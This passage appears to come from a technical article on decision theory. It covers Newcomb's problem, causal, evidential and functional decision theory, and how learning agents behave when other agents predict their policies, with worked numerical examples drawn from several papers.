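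EDT also implies that an agent should sometimes pay to avoid information. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the box unless the agent pays $100,000. An EDT agent knows it would take both boxes after seeing inside, because its choice would no longer be evidence about the contents. If the prediction is 95% accurate about the agent's final choice, refusing to pay is worth $51,000, while paying and then taking one box is worth $850,000. A Bayes-optimal learner in the repeated game would never pay to avoid learning the other player's type. The encyclopedia entry cites a 2024 proof by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information.

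### Uncertainty about what causes what

The CDT calculation assumes that the agent is certain its choice can't affect the opaque box. A real agent might not be. Suppose it gives probability q to the hypothesis that the contents respond causally and perfectly to its choice, perhaps through a hidden mechanism that fills or empties the box as the agent reaches for it. Otherwise the contents are already fixed, and the box is full with probability c. The agent's choices then have these values:

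| | Value by Lewis's formula |
|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000q + (1 − q) × 1,000,000c |
| Take both boxes | 1,000q + (1 − q) × (1,000,000c + 1,000) |

The value of taking one box minus the value of taking both is 999,000q − 1,000(1 − q), which simplifies to 1,000,000q − 1,000. The agent should therefore take one box if q exceeds 0.001, whatever the value of c. If q is 0.01, taking one box is better by $9,000.

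Two CDT agents can therefore choose differently because their priors differ. A CDT agent with q = 0.01 takes one box, as does an EDT agent that is sure the contents are fixed, although the two would use the same prior differently. Nozick's problem removes the disagreement about priors by stipulating that the predictor has already made its prediction, but no one can guarantee this for an agent that meets such a predictor in practice.

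A record of correct predictions wouldn't help to determine q, the probability that the boxes' contents respond to the choice, because a thousand correct predictions in a row are equally likely whether the contents respond or the predictor foresaw the choices. The agent could test the two hypotheses by tossing a coin after the predictor has prepared the boxes, and choosing according to the result. If the contents respond to the choice, they will match it every time. If the predictor had to guess, they will match half the time. An agent that starts with q at one in a million would raise it to 0.00102 after ten matches in a row, and would then take one box.

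The predictor must be unable to foresee how the coin lands. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make the same point about experiments in general. To estimate the quantities CDT needs, an experimenter has to assign acts at random from outside the system, whereas EDT needs only records of similar agents who faced the same choice.

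The threshold for q is so low because the million is a thousand times as large as the other prize. In the repeated game, suppose the learner assigns probability q to the other player seeing its current move and copying it nine times in ten. Otherwise, it expects the other player to cooperate with probability 1/2, whatever the learner does. Cooperating is worth 2.7q + 1.5(1 − q) in the current round, and defecting is worth 1.4q + 3(1 − q). A learner that follows CDT and cares only about this round should cooperate if q exceeds about 0.54.

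### When deciding changes the probabilities

An agent may also learn something about the dependency hypotheses while deciding. Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, argues that CDT goes wrong in such cases because it holds P(K) fixed. In one of his examples, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but not if he would die too. He is confident that he isn't a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button. According to CDT, he should press it given his current probabilities, even though he should expect to die if he does.

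Egan's other main example concerns an assassin who may have a brain lesion. *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (Joyce, 2011) assigns numbers to it. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −30 and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a lesion that makes them certain to miss and raises the chance that they would shoot from 10% to 80%. People without the lesion always hit if they shoot.

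Before deciding, the agent has a 20% chance of having the lesion, so the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and CDT seems to recommend it. But in a group of 100 people, 16 with the lesion and 8 without it would shoot. Someone who shoots therefore has a two-thirds chance of having the lesion, which makes the expected value −16.7. Egan concludes that shooting is irrational, although he accepts the usual objections to EDT and offers no third theory.

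Joyce defends CDT by arguing that the agent shouldn't act on its first calculation. He compares an agent that does so to a blackjack player who decides whether to take another card without looking at her second card, even though she could look for free. When the agent finds that shooting looks better than not shooting, it gains evidence that it will shoot, and therefore that it has the lesion. Before acting, it should update on this evidence, recalculate the value of shooting, and update again.

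The process stops when the probability of the lesion is 0.25, because both options then have the same value. If shooting remains equally strong evidence of the lesion throughout, the agent is then 32% likely to shoot, up from 24% at the start. Joyce holds that either choice is rational at this point. The need for these updates is not apparent in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the agent believes about the prediction.

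Like the tickle defense, Joyce's reply treats an agent's inclinations as evidence to use before acting. It answers the charge that CDT tells people to shoot at once, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks shooting is clearly wrong, because CDT still permits it. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* defends CDT in a related way, arguing that Egan judges the choice under a different description of the situation from the one CDT evaluates, but it concedes that CDT can recommend acts that look worse once the agent has decided on them. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem hasn't already persuaded someone to reject CDT, Egan's cases give them no new reason to do so.

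Another response, proposed in Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020), is to revise the formula so that an agent heeds news about how much an act would improve things but ignores news about how good things already are. An agent should still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so adds $1,000 whatever was predicted. With Joyce's numbers, people who shoot leave things 16.7 worse on average than if they had refrained. People who refrain have only a 1 in 19 chance of having the lesion, so they leave things 7.9 worse on average than if they had shot. Refraining is therefore better by this standard.

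Soares and Levinstein press the objection with a story in which Death has predicted which city the agent will be in tomorrow and will wait there. The agent values its life at $1,000 and can either stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. The more likely it thinks it is to choose one city, the more attractive the other becomes. Following Joyce's method, it ends up 50.05% likely to stay and values each option at $499.50, even though Death predicts perfectly and the agent will die in either city.

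Suppose someone sells a coin that Death can't predict, and the agent can let the coin choose the city. This would really give it a 50% chance of survival. But an agent that follows CDT already thinks it has about that chance without the coin, so it values using the coin at $499.50 too and won't pay anything for it. Its probabilities for Death's location are reasonable while it is undecided, but it wrongly treats that location as independent of its choice when it compares the options.

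### Whether the list of hypotheses is too short

Soares and Levinstein conclude that the dependency hypotheses in causal decision theory (CDT) are "systematically impoverished". Each describes what an act would physically cause but leaves out dependence that arises because another agent is running or predicting the same decision procedure. They propose functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent considers what would happen if its decision algorithm produced a different output. That change would apply wherever the algorithm runs, including in a predictor's model of the agent.

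In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program, an agent that follows CDT considers two hypotheses about its twin: that it will cooperate whatever the agent does, and that it will defect whatever the agent does. Defecting is better under both, so it defects. FDT adds the hypothesis that the twin will do whatever the agent's algorithm outputs. With the payoffs of the repeated game, cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting is worth 1, so the agent cooperates. An agent that follows EDT also cooperates with an exact copy. If the twin is only similar and matches the agent's move with probability p, cooperating has the higher expected value under EDT when p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

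FDT also agrees with EDT in Newcomb's problem, but not about the termites. An FDT agent refuses to pay because whether the homeowner gets the letter depends on her algorithm, but whether she has termites doesn't. In the story about Death, the agent sees that it will die in either city, so it stays in Damascus to save the dollar. It will buy the unpredictable coin if it can.

A causal theorist can reply that many of these apparent failures come from an incomplete model of the world. An agent that expects to meet others again should count how its act affects its reputation and its own later habits. In the repeated game, the learner often cooperates because a responsive player would punish defection, which is ordinary causal reasoning. Similarly, suppose the agent will face Newcomb's predictor once more. If taking one box today raises the chance of a full box next time by more than 0.1 percentage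 points, the expected gain exceeds the $1,000 it gives up.

According to the encyclopedia entry, causal theorists can also recommend that an agent cultivate a disposition to take one box before the prediction is made, because the disposition will cause the predictor to fill it. This explains much of the value of honesty and a good reputation without a new theory. But it doesn't cover an agent that first hears of the game after the predictor has filled the box, will never play again, and knows that nobody will find out what it did. Under CDT, that agent should still take both boxes. Causal theorists accept this result, while defenders of FDT consider it the mistake that needs correcting.

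The causal theorist could also add the twin hypothesis to the list. Lewis's formula would then recommend cooperation too, and the remaining disagreement would be over whether the twin's move depends on the agent's in the required sense. The twin's move doesn't physically depend on the agent's, because if a fault in the machine changed one program's move at the last moment, the other would still make its original move.

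A difficulty for FDT is that the agent has to work out what would follow from something logically impossible, since a deterministic program that cooperates in a given situation can't also defect in it. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that a full version of FDT needs both a theory of such cases and a way to measure how similar two algorithms are. An imperfect copy might think like the agent in some situations and differently in others, and FDT doesn't yet specify how much we should infer about one's output from the other's.

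### Where each theory intervenes

MacDermott and colleagues represent these theories in one kind of diagram, the mechanised causal graph. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has variables for the agent's decision, the prediction and the payoff. The mechanised version adds a variable for the mechanism that determines each of these. The decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what the agent does after each possible observation. Arrows run from the decision rule to the decision and to the predictor's mechanism, and from that mechanism to the prediction. The decision and the prediction determine the payoff.

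| Theory | Quantity it maximizes | Effect on the prediction in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[payoff given decision] | The decision is evidence about the rule, and therefore about the prediction |
| CDT | E[payoff given do(decision)] | None, because the intervention cuts the link between the rule and the decision |
| FDT | E[payoff given do(decision rule)] | A different rule leads to a different prediction |

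The environment models in the earlier sections take a history and an action as inputs, so a learner that plans with them treats its decisions as interventions. If another agent responds to a prediction of the learner's policy, the same action can get different responses under different policies, so the model also needs the policy as an input.

EDT and CDT also take account of what the agent has already observed. This matters when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor puts $1 million in the second box if it predicts that the agent, seeing it full, will take only that box. Once the agent sees the million, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. A 99% accurate predictor will usually foresee this, so an agent that follows either theory earns $11,000 on average. If it could commit beforehand to leaving the $1,000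 when it sees the million, it would average $990,010.

An updateless theory gets this benefit without a prior commitment. It chooses the whole decision rule by its expected payoff before any observation, and the agent then follows that rule whatever it sees. FDT, as MacDermott and colleagues define it, differs from CDT both in being updateless and in letting the agent's rule determine the behavior of its copies. They combine these two features separately with each way of calculating expected payoffs, which gives six theories:

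| | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that chooses a rule instead of an act can get the million from a predictor that reads the rule, even with an ordinary view of causation. Choosing a rule isn't enough for cooperation with a twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a physical causal graph, the source code the two programs share is a common cause of their rules, so changing one program's rule leaves the other's unchanged. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats the intervention as a change in what the source code computes wherever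 it runs, so the twin's rule changes too.

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem only makes sense if the predictor predicts the agent's decision rule, or part of it. If the predictor only had to predict how many boxes the agent would take, it would always be wrong about an agent that takes one box if and only if the million is missing. It can avoid this contradiction by predicting only what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

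The theories also differ in how an agent could learn the model it needs. For updateless CDT, an experimenter would randomly assign decision rules, rather than single acts, to a group of agents. FDT requires knowing the effects of intervening on the logical output of an algorithm, and nobody knows what experiment could reveal them, even in principle. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest updateless EDT as an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs only observations of how agents with different rules have fared, and it seems to differ from FDT only on problems that philosophers consider poorly defined. A trained agent may come to follow a theory other than the correct one.

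## What learning agents do when others predict their policy

Most reinforcement-learning programs contain no decision theory. They try actions, record the rewards and repeat the actions that led to high rewards. In a Newcomb-like problem, where the outcome depends on how the agent decides and not only on what its action causes, such a program can still end up acting as CDT or EDT recommends. Which one it resembles depends on how it learns and on exactly what the other agent predicts.

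### Rewards that depend on the policy

Suppose a company tests whether its driverless cars should drive carefully or aggressively. Each day, each car uses a randomly chosen style, and other drivers can't tell which. Careful driving will probably win, because the fall in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) that this result may not hold once careful cars are widespread. Other drivers will know that these cars rarely take risks, and may cut them off or refuse to give way, as people have reportedly done to timid driverless cars. The test measures only the effect of careful actions, so it misses how other drivers respond to a policy of driving carefully.

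Bell and colleagues model such cases as Newcomb-like decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend on the current state s and the action a. In a Newcomb-like decision process they also depend on the policy π, so the transition function is T(s, a, π) and the reward function is R(s, a, s′, π), where s′ is the next state. Both functions also cover actions that the agent never takes under π, and describe the result of taking such an action in a world that has adapted to π.

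The other agents in this model need not respond rationally, unlike players in standard game theory. Most of the results assume T and R change continuously with the policy. Bell and colleagues think this is often realistic, because even a predictor with the agent's source code may have to run it many times to estimate the agent's action probabilities.

The repeated game can take this form too. Suppose the other player can read the learner's policy but can't foresee its random draws. If the policy is to cooperate with probability p, the other player also cooperates with probability p. On average, cooperating then earns 3p and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1.

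| Learner's probability of cooperating | Average reward when it cooperates | Average reward when it defects | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, defecting earns more than cooperating. But the policy's average reward, 1 + 3p − p², rises with p, so the best policy is to cooperate every time.

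### Why learners end up with ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. In a game with only one state, the learner updates its estimate after each reward r by

Q(a) ← Q(a) + η(r − Q(a)),

where η is a learning rate. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It also explores the other actions, less and less often but without ever stopping.

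A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best, given that the agent follows this policy. The idea comes from philosophical decision theory. If q_π(s, a) is the true expected future reward from taking a in s and otherwise following π, then π is ratifiable when

π(a | s) > 0 only if q_π(s, a) = max over b of q_π(s, b).

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, at least in the states that the learner keeps visiting. The theorem requires the learner to be greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability of taking an action with a clearly lower estimate falls to zero. It also requires the learner's estimates to become accurate if its policy converges. Q-learning and similar methods meet this second requirement in continuous problems if they store a separate estimate for each state and action, explore forever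 and use suitable learning rates.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the policy converges to some π that takes action a with positive probability, although action b is better by d when the agent follows π. Because the estimates become accurate, Q(b) exceeds Q(a) by at least d/2 from some point on. The learner is greedy in the limit, so its probability of taking a falls to zero. But π takes a with positive probability, so the policy can't have converged to π.

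In the game with the player who reads policies, always defecting is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that starts out cooperating nine times in ten finds that defecting earns 4.6 on average and cooperating earns 2.7, so it defects more. The other player then cooperates less, which lowers both averages, but defecting still looks better. The learner ends up earning 1 per round when it could have earned 3. This can happen even if each of its estimates correctly describes what an action earns under its current policy. Bell and colleagues obtain the same result in a version of Newcomb's problem, where the learner can converge only to taking both boxes.

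More policies can last if the learner stops exploring. Its estimates then only need to be accurate for the actions it keeps taking, so any policy that always takes the same action can last, including always cooperating. But some of the best policies still can't. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, two actions both earn less as the policy moves away from an even mixture, and the first always earns 1 more than the second. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time, but a learner would learn that the first action earns more and abandon the mixture.

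A ratifiable policy can be the best one. Against a rock-paper-scissors player who knows the learner's policy, some value-based learners find the best policy, which is to choose each move with equal probability. In other games, the outcome can depend on how learning starts. Suppose two players use the same policy, and each earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing if they differ. Always choosing A, always choosing B and choosing A a third of the time are all ratifiable, but the last earns only 2/3 on average.

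### Learners that never settle

Every continuous Newcomb-like decision process has a ratifiable policy, but a learning agent may be unable to reach one. Suppose Death waits in whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will choose, and the agent earns 10 if it avoids him and 0 otherwise. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average. Many agents use an ε-greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest estimated value except for a small probability ε of exploring. Such an agent never chooses evenly between the cities, so its policy can't converge.

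On any one day the agent strongly favors one city, though over the years it may spend half its days in Damascus and half in Aleppo. Death predicts each day's policy. If ε is 0.01, the agent earns about 0.2 a day.

A softmax learner can mix its actions, giving each a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where the "temperature" β slowly falls to zero. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of the story in which meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

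Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions and proved that the softmax learner's policy almost surely never converges in it. The only ratifiable policy is again an even mixture, but whenever the learner's policy gets close to that mixture, the rewards push it away.

The same thing seems to happen in a more natural game, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The other player copies the learner's probabilities, and the learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. If the learner always played rock, every round would be a draw. But an occasional paper would then win, so the learner moves to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. In experiments with an ε-greedy learner, these cycles kept getting longer, and even the overall share of rounds in which it played rock did not settle. Bell and colleagues have not proved that this continues forever.

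They still consider value-based learning useful around predictors, because most of a driverless car's surroundings respond only to what it does and the methods are already well developed. They hope to extend these methods so that a program can detect and correct such failures. Learning the expected reward of each whole policy would avoid the problem in principle, but nobody yet knows how practical that is.

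### Whether the prediction tracks the action or the policy

Learning from rewards can also lead to the opposite behavior. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) considers an agent that faces a series of similar Newcomb-like problems and repeats the actions that were followed by high rewards, a rule psychologists call the law of effect. The paper shows that this rule results in EDT, because after enough problems the average reward that followed an action approaches the expected reward given that action, which is the quantity EDT maximizes.

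The two results are compatible because the predictors differ. The player who knows the seed of the learner's random number generator, and matches its moves nine times in ten, predicts the move itself. The learner's reward has averaged 2.7 after cooperation and 1.4 after defection, so repeating the action with the higher average leads it to cooperate.

The player who reads policies knows only the probability p that the learner cooperates, so for a fixed p, the learner's action in a given round carries no information about the other player's move. At p = 0.9, the learner's average payoff is 2.7 after cooperating and 4.6 after defecting, so it moves towards defection.

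| What the other player predicts | What the learner assigns values to | What it learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| The move | Moves | Cooperate |
| The policy | Moves | Defect |
| The policy | Whole policies | Cooperate |

The last row describes a learner that tries complete policies and compares their average rewards. Always cooperating earns 3 and always defecting earns 1. Bell and colleagues report that earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems mostly used such learners and usually found that they converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected value.

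They also note that the usual version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor foresees the action with a fixed accuracy, can be modelled as an ordinary Markov decision process. They consider predicting policies more realistic for AI systems, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, and anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities of its actions.

A learner can miss the difference if it pools records from a period in which its policy changed. Suppose it played against the player who reads policies, cooperating with probability 0.9 in half of the rounds and 0.1 in the other half. Over the whole record, cooperation earned an average of 2.46 and defection 1.72, although defection earned more within each half. This is because most of the learner's cooperative moves came from the half in which the other player usually cooperated too. The policy is a confounder, since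 it influenced both players' moves. A learner that relied on the pooled record would cooperate, while one that gave more weight to recent rounds would find that defection earns more.

### Evidence from the next action or from the whole policy

An agent that plans with an explicit model has to settle what its own future actions tell it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider an agent whose environment has a hidden state s that can influence both what the agent does and what it observes. To predict its next observation e after a history h and an action a, the agent averages over the hidden states:

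Σ P(s | …) P(e | s, h, a).

Sequential CDT and an action-evidential version of EDT differ only in the evidence they use for s. A policy-evidential version of EDT uses more evidence for s, and its forecast of e given s also depends on the actions the policy would take later.

| Theory | Belief about the hidden state |
|---|---|
| Sequential CDT | P(s \| h) |
| Action-evidential theory | P(s \| h, next action) |
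| Policy-evidential theory | P(s \| h, all actions the policy would take from now on) |

EDT splits into two theories when there are several steps, but CDT does not. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole future policy gives the same forecast for the next observation as intervening on the next action alone, because later interventions are not evidence about the hidden state s. In all three theories, the agent's past actions, which are part of h, count as evidence about s, whereas the Bayesian learner in the repeated game learns nothing from its own past moves.

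In one of their examples, a parasite makes people sick and also attracts them to cats. The agent may later meet a kitten, and it can first pay to see a doctor, who would remove any parasite. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet the kitten. It treats this plan as evidence that it has no parasite, so it doesn't see the doctor. The action-evidential agent gets no such evidence until it meets a kitten, so it pays to see the doctor. The causal agent also sees the doctor, but it is willing to pet the kitten because petting doesn't cause the parasite.

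In a second example, the agent can pay $300,000 before Newcomb's game for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if the predictor has not yet made its prediction. The fine exceeds the $1,000 the agent would gain from the second box, so the agent will take one box, and the predictor will foresee this. The agent ends up with $700,000 instead of $1,000. Both evidential agents would take one box anyway, so they keep the $300,000.

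Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by how much utility the agents get. By that standard, the causal agent does badly in the Newcomb problems and the evidential agents do badly when the kitten appears, so they regard none of the three theories as final. Defenders of causal decision theory would reject that standard for Newcomb's problem.

### What an ordinary environment model can express

An ordinary environment model takes a history and an action as inputs. It can represent the player with the seed by assigning a probability of 0.9 to a matching move, but it treats the match as an effect of the learner's move. To show that this changes what a causal agent does, Everitt and colleagues merge a model's several hidden states into one without changing the probability of any sequence of actions and observations. The evidential agents behave as before, but the causal agent now behaves like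 the action-evidential one because it no longer has a hidden cause to hold fixed.

A causal agent would therefore defect if it had a model of the seed and cooperate if it had the merged model, even though both models fit the records equally well. Everitt and colleagues say there is no general principle yet for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

The player who reads policies is harder to represent because p is not among the model's inputs. The history can partly substitute for p. If the learner has cooperated in 90 of the last 100 rounds, p is probably close to 0.9, and a model could predict the other player's moves from that frequency. But if the learner changed its policy, this model would predict a gradual response as the frequency changed, whereas the other player would respond to the new policy at once.

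An agent could also learn the causal structure. Stuart Armstrong proposed this on a forum in 2020 under the name ACDT. His agent follows CDT, but considers several causal graphs and uses experience to decide among them. Some graphs contain an extra arrow from the agent's decision to another agent's prediction, even if the decision doesn't physically affect the prediction. If such a graph fits best, the agent has in effect learned that it is predictable.

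Suppose a learner starts with a 1% probability that the causal graph has an arrow from its move to the other player's, making the two moves match nine times in ten. If there is no arrow, it expects the other player to cooperate half the time whatever it does. Each match multiplies the odds on the arrow by 1.8, and each mismatch divides them by 5. The probability of the arrow rises to 0.29 after nine matches in ten rounds, and to 0.94 after 18 in twenty. The learner then cooperates, because 0.94 is above the single-round threshold of about 0.54 from the previous section.

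This works against a player who predicts moves. Against the player who reads policies, a learner that keeps p at 0.5 sees the two moves match only half the time. This is evidence against the arrow, so the learner defects. To discover that the other player reads its policy, the learner would have to vary that policy and consider graphs in which the arrow starts from the policy. Even where an arrow from the move fits the records, it may fail a test in which the learner chooses its move by flipping a coin that the other player can't foresee.

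### Agents that include themselves in their models

Meulemans and colleagues take a different route to cooperation, in which the agent's model of the world contains the agent itself. They call each hypothesis a universe. A universe λ gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for its observations, so it combines a policy for the agent with an environment that may contain other agents. The embedded Bayesian agent starts with a prior w(λ) and updates it twice in each round. After its own action a, it uses

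w(λ | h, a) ∝ w(λ | h) × λ(a | h),

and after the observation e, it multiplies each weight by λ(e | h, a) and rescales. The first step restores the factor that an ordinary Bayesian learner leaves out, the probability of the learner's own action.

Whether this factor matters depends on the prior. If the prior probability of every universe is the product of a probability for its policy and one for its environment, the agent learns only about its own policy from its actions, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. Its actions become evidence about others only if the prior links policy and environment, for instance by giving extra weight to universes in which another agent runs the same program.

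They give several reasons for a link. Two AI systems may be copies of one base model, and people share genes. Agents that face similar tasks may also arrive at similar solutions independently. A prior that favors short descriptions builds in the link too, because a universe with two copies of one program takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different programs of the same length. Meulemans and colleagues measure the link for a universe with policy π and environment ν by

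log [w(λ) / (w(π) w(ν))].

Averaged over the prior, this is the mutual information between policy and environment.

Treating one's own actions as evidence also produces the delusions of sequence models, which treat their own choices as if a better-informed expert had made them. The embedded agent's hypotheses are about its own policy, and its predictions of its own actions become accurate in the long run if its prior gives positive probability to the universe it is in. Early on, it could still make the same mistake if its prior gave too much weight to universes that contain a well-informed version of itself.

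Meulemans and colleagues analyze a prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent cares only about the current round. It assigns prior probability α to the other agent having the same policy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is drawn independently from the same list of deterministic policies. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates when it is more than 50% sure that the other agent has the same policy.

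The agents always make the same move, because they have the same prior and break ties in the same way. At first they defect, but every round of identical moves is evidence that they are copies. Let m_k be the prior probability that a policy from the list would defect in the first k rounds against a player who also defects. After k such rounds, the probability that the other player is a copy is

α / (α + (1 − α) m_k).

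Suppose α is 0.1, policies that would defect forever against a defector get 5% of the prior, and each round eliminates half of the remaining weight on the other policies.

| Rounds of mutual defection | m_k | Probability that the other player is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.504 |

Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. If α were 0.04, they would defect forever, because m_k never falls below 0.05 and the probability could therefore never rise above 0.45. The outcome therefore depends on the prior, even though the agents really are identical.

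In this example, the probability of the copy hypothesis would drop to zero if the two players ever made different moves, and each agent would defect from then on. An impostor could imitate the agent for four rounds and exploit it in the fifth, but only once. However, a single wrong move caused by a faulty connection would also permanently end cooperation between real copies. A prior that allowed for imperfect copies could let cooperation survive such errors, but it would also give impostors more chances to exploit the agent.

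The general result extends Kalai and Lehrer's theorem about Bayesian players. It covers an infinitely repeated game in which each agent sees every move and knows its own payoffs. Each agent plays the policy that is best according to its own forecasts, and it treats its own action as evidence when making them. Its prior must contain a grain of truth about the actual universe, including the agent itself. The prior must also contain a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that it assigns a positive probability to every possible history and action. Otherwise, the agent couldn't predict what would follow an action it was certain it would not take.

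Under these conditions, the agents eventually reach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, to within any chosen ε. Each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs are within ε of the true probabilities for the play that occurs. If all the agents also have the same prior over universes, their play approaches an embedded equilibrium, in which they all use the same rule to predict what would follow from a deviation. Mutual cooperation between twins in a prisoner's dilemma played once can be such an equilibrium, although it is never a Nash equilibrium.

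The grain of truth condition is hard to satisfy because the universe the agent has to consider includes its own planning method and prior. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy it with reflective oracles and with a related construction of their own. Both describe ideal agents that no one could run as programs.

The equilibrium result is also not very informative about games where the agents have to learn their rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in these games, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. An agent that expects any change of policy to be disastrous never tests that belief, like the dogmatic players of matching pennies.

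An ordinary Bayesian agent can also reach cooperation in this wider setting. Meulemans and colleagues give it a prior probability α for an environment that copies its move, and it starts to cooperate when α exceeds the same threshold as for the embedded agent. It falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player's. They argue that simplicity justifies a high probability for identical agents more easily than for an environment that happens to copy. For an engineer, the difference may matter when the opponent changes. A model that attributes the matching moves to shared code can predict that they will stop matching when one of the programs is updated, while a model of a copying environment gives no reason to expect this.

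### Planning for the worst case

The agents considered so far need a prior that contains the truth, or something close to it. Infra-Bayesianism, introduced in 2020 by Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor, is for agents whose models all leave something out. It separates uncertainty that an agent can express as probabilities from Knightian uncertainty, where the agent has no grounds for choosing particular probabilities. The agent averages over the first kind as usual, but for the second it keeps a set of models and judges each policy by the model under which that policy does worst.

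In the version that Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, turned into a working program, each item in the set values a plan with rewards f at

c E[f] + b,

where E is the average under one probability model, c is a weight and b is a fixed amount. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the program adds the value the plan would have had in them to b instead of discarding it. This keeps later choices consistent with the plan that looked best at the start.

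Aryal and colleagues first checked that the program matches a Bayesian agent when the program has no Knightian uncertainty. The two agents had identical results on four problems with two levers.

They then tested it on Newcomb's problem with $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the transparent one. The predictor reads the probability p with which the agent takes one box. If its accuracy is A, it predicts one box with probability p(2A − 1) + (1 − A). A policy is therefore worth

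10 × [p(2A − 1) + (1 − A)] + (1 − p),

which rises with p when A is above 0.55. In simulations of 1,000 episodes, the program took one box above this accuracy and both boxes below it, as the formula requires.

The program succeeded at planning rather than learning, because the researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It also didn't need its caution. Any program with the same information that compared whole policies by expected reward would have made the same choices, including cooperating in the game with the player who reads policies.

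The program's treatment of Knightian uncertainty matters more in the "trap" experiment. One lever pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent must learn which is which. In risky worlds, the better lever also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent leaves that probability unspecified. Regret in the table is the median total shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows which world they are in.

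| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% sure of a risky world | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% sure of a risky world | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% sure of a risky world | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian agent had. The results table has no Bayesian agent in a safe world with a prior that wrongly predicted danger, which would have been a useful comparison.

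In another experiment, the result depended even more on which agents the infra-Bayesian agent was compared with. The first lever's chance of giving a reward was between 0.3 and 0.7, the second's was between 0.4 and 0.8, and both could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second lever, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It did better in the worst case than the Bayesian agents, but each of those agents was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have pulled the second lever too.

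None of these experiments involved an opponent who reacts over many rounds, and the program can't yet handle changing states. In the long game with responsive, unconditional and grim players, never defecting earns 2.7 per round against all three, while a test earns only 1.4 if the player is grim. An agent that followed the program's rule and had Knightian uncertainty over the three types would therefore never test, even if only one player in a million were grim.

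### Ignoring one's influence on other agents

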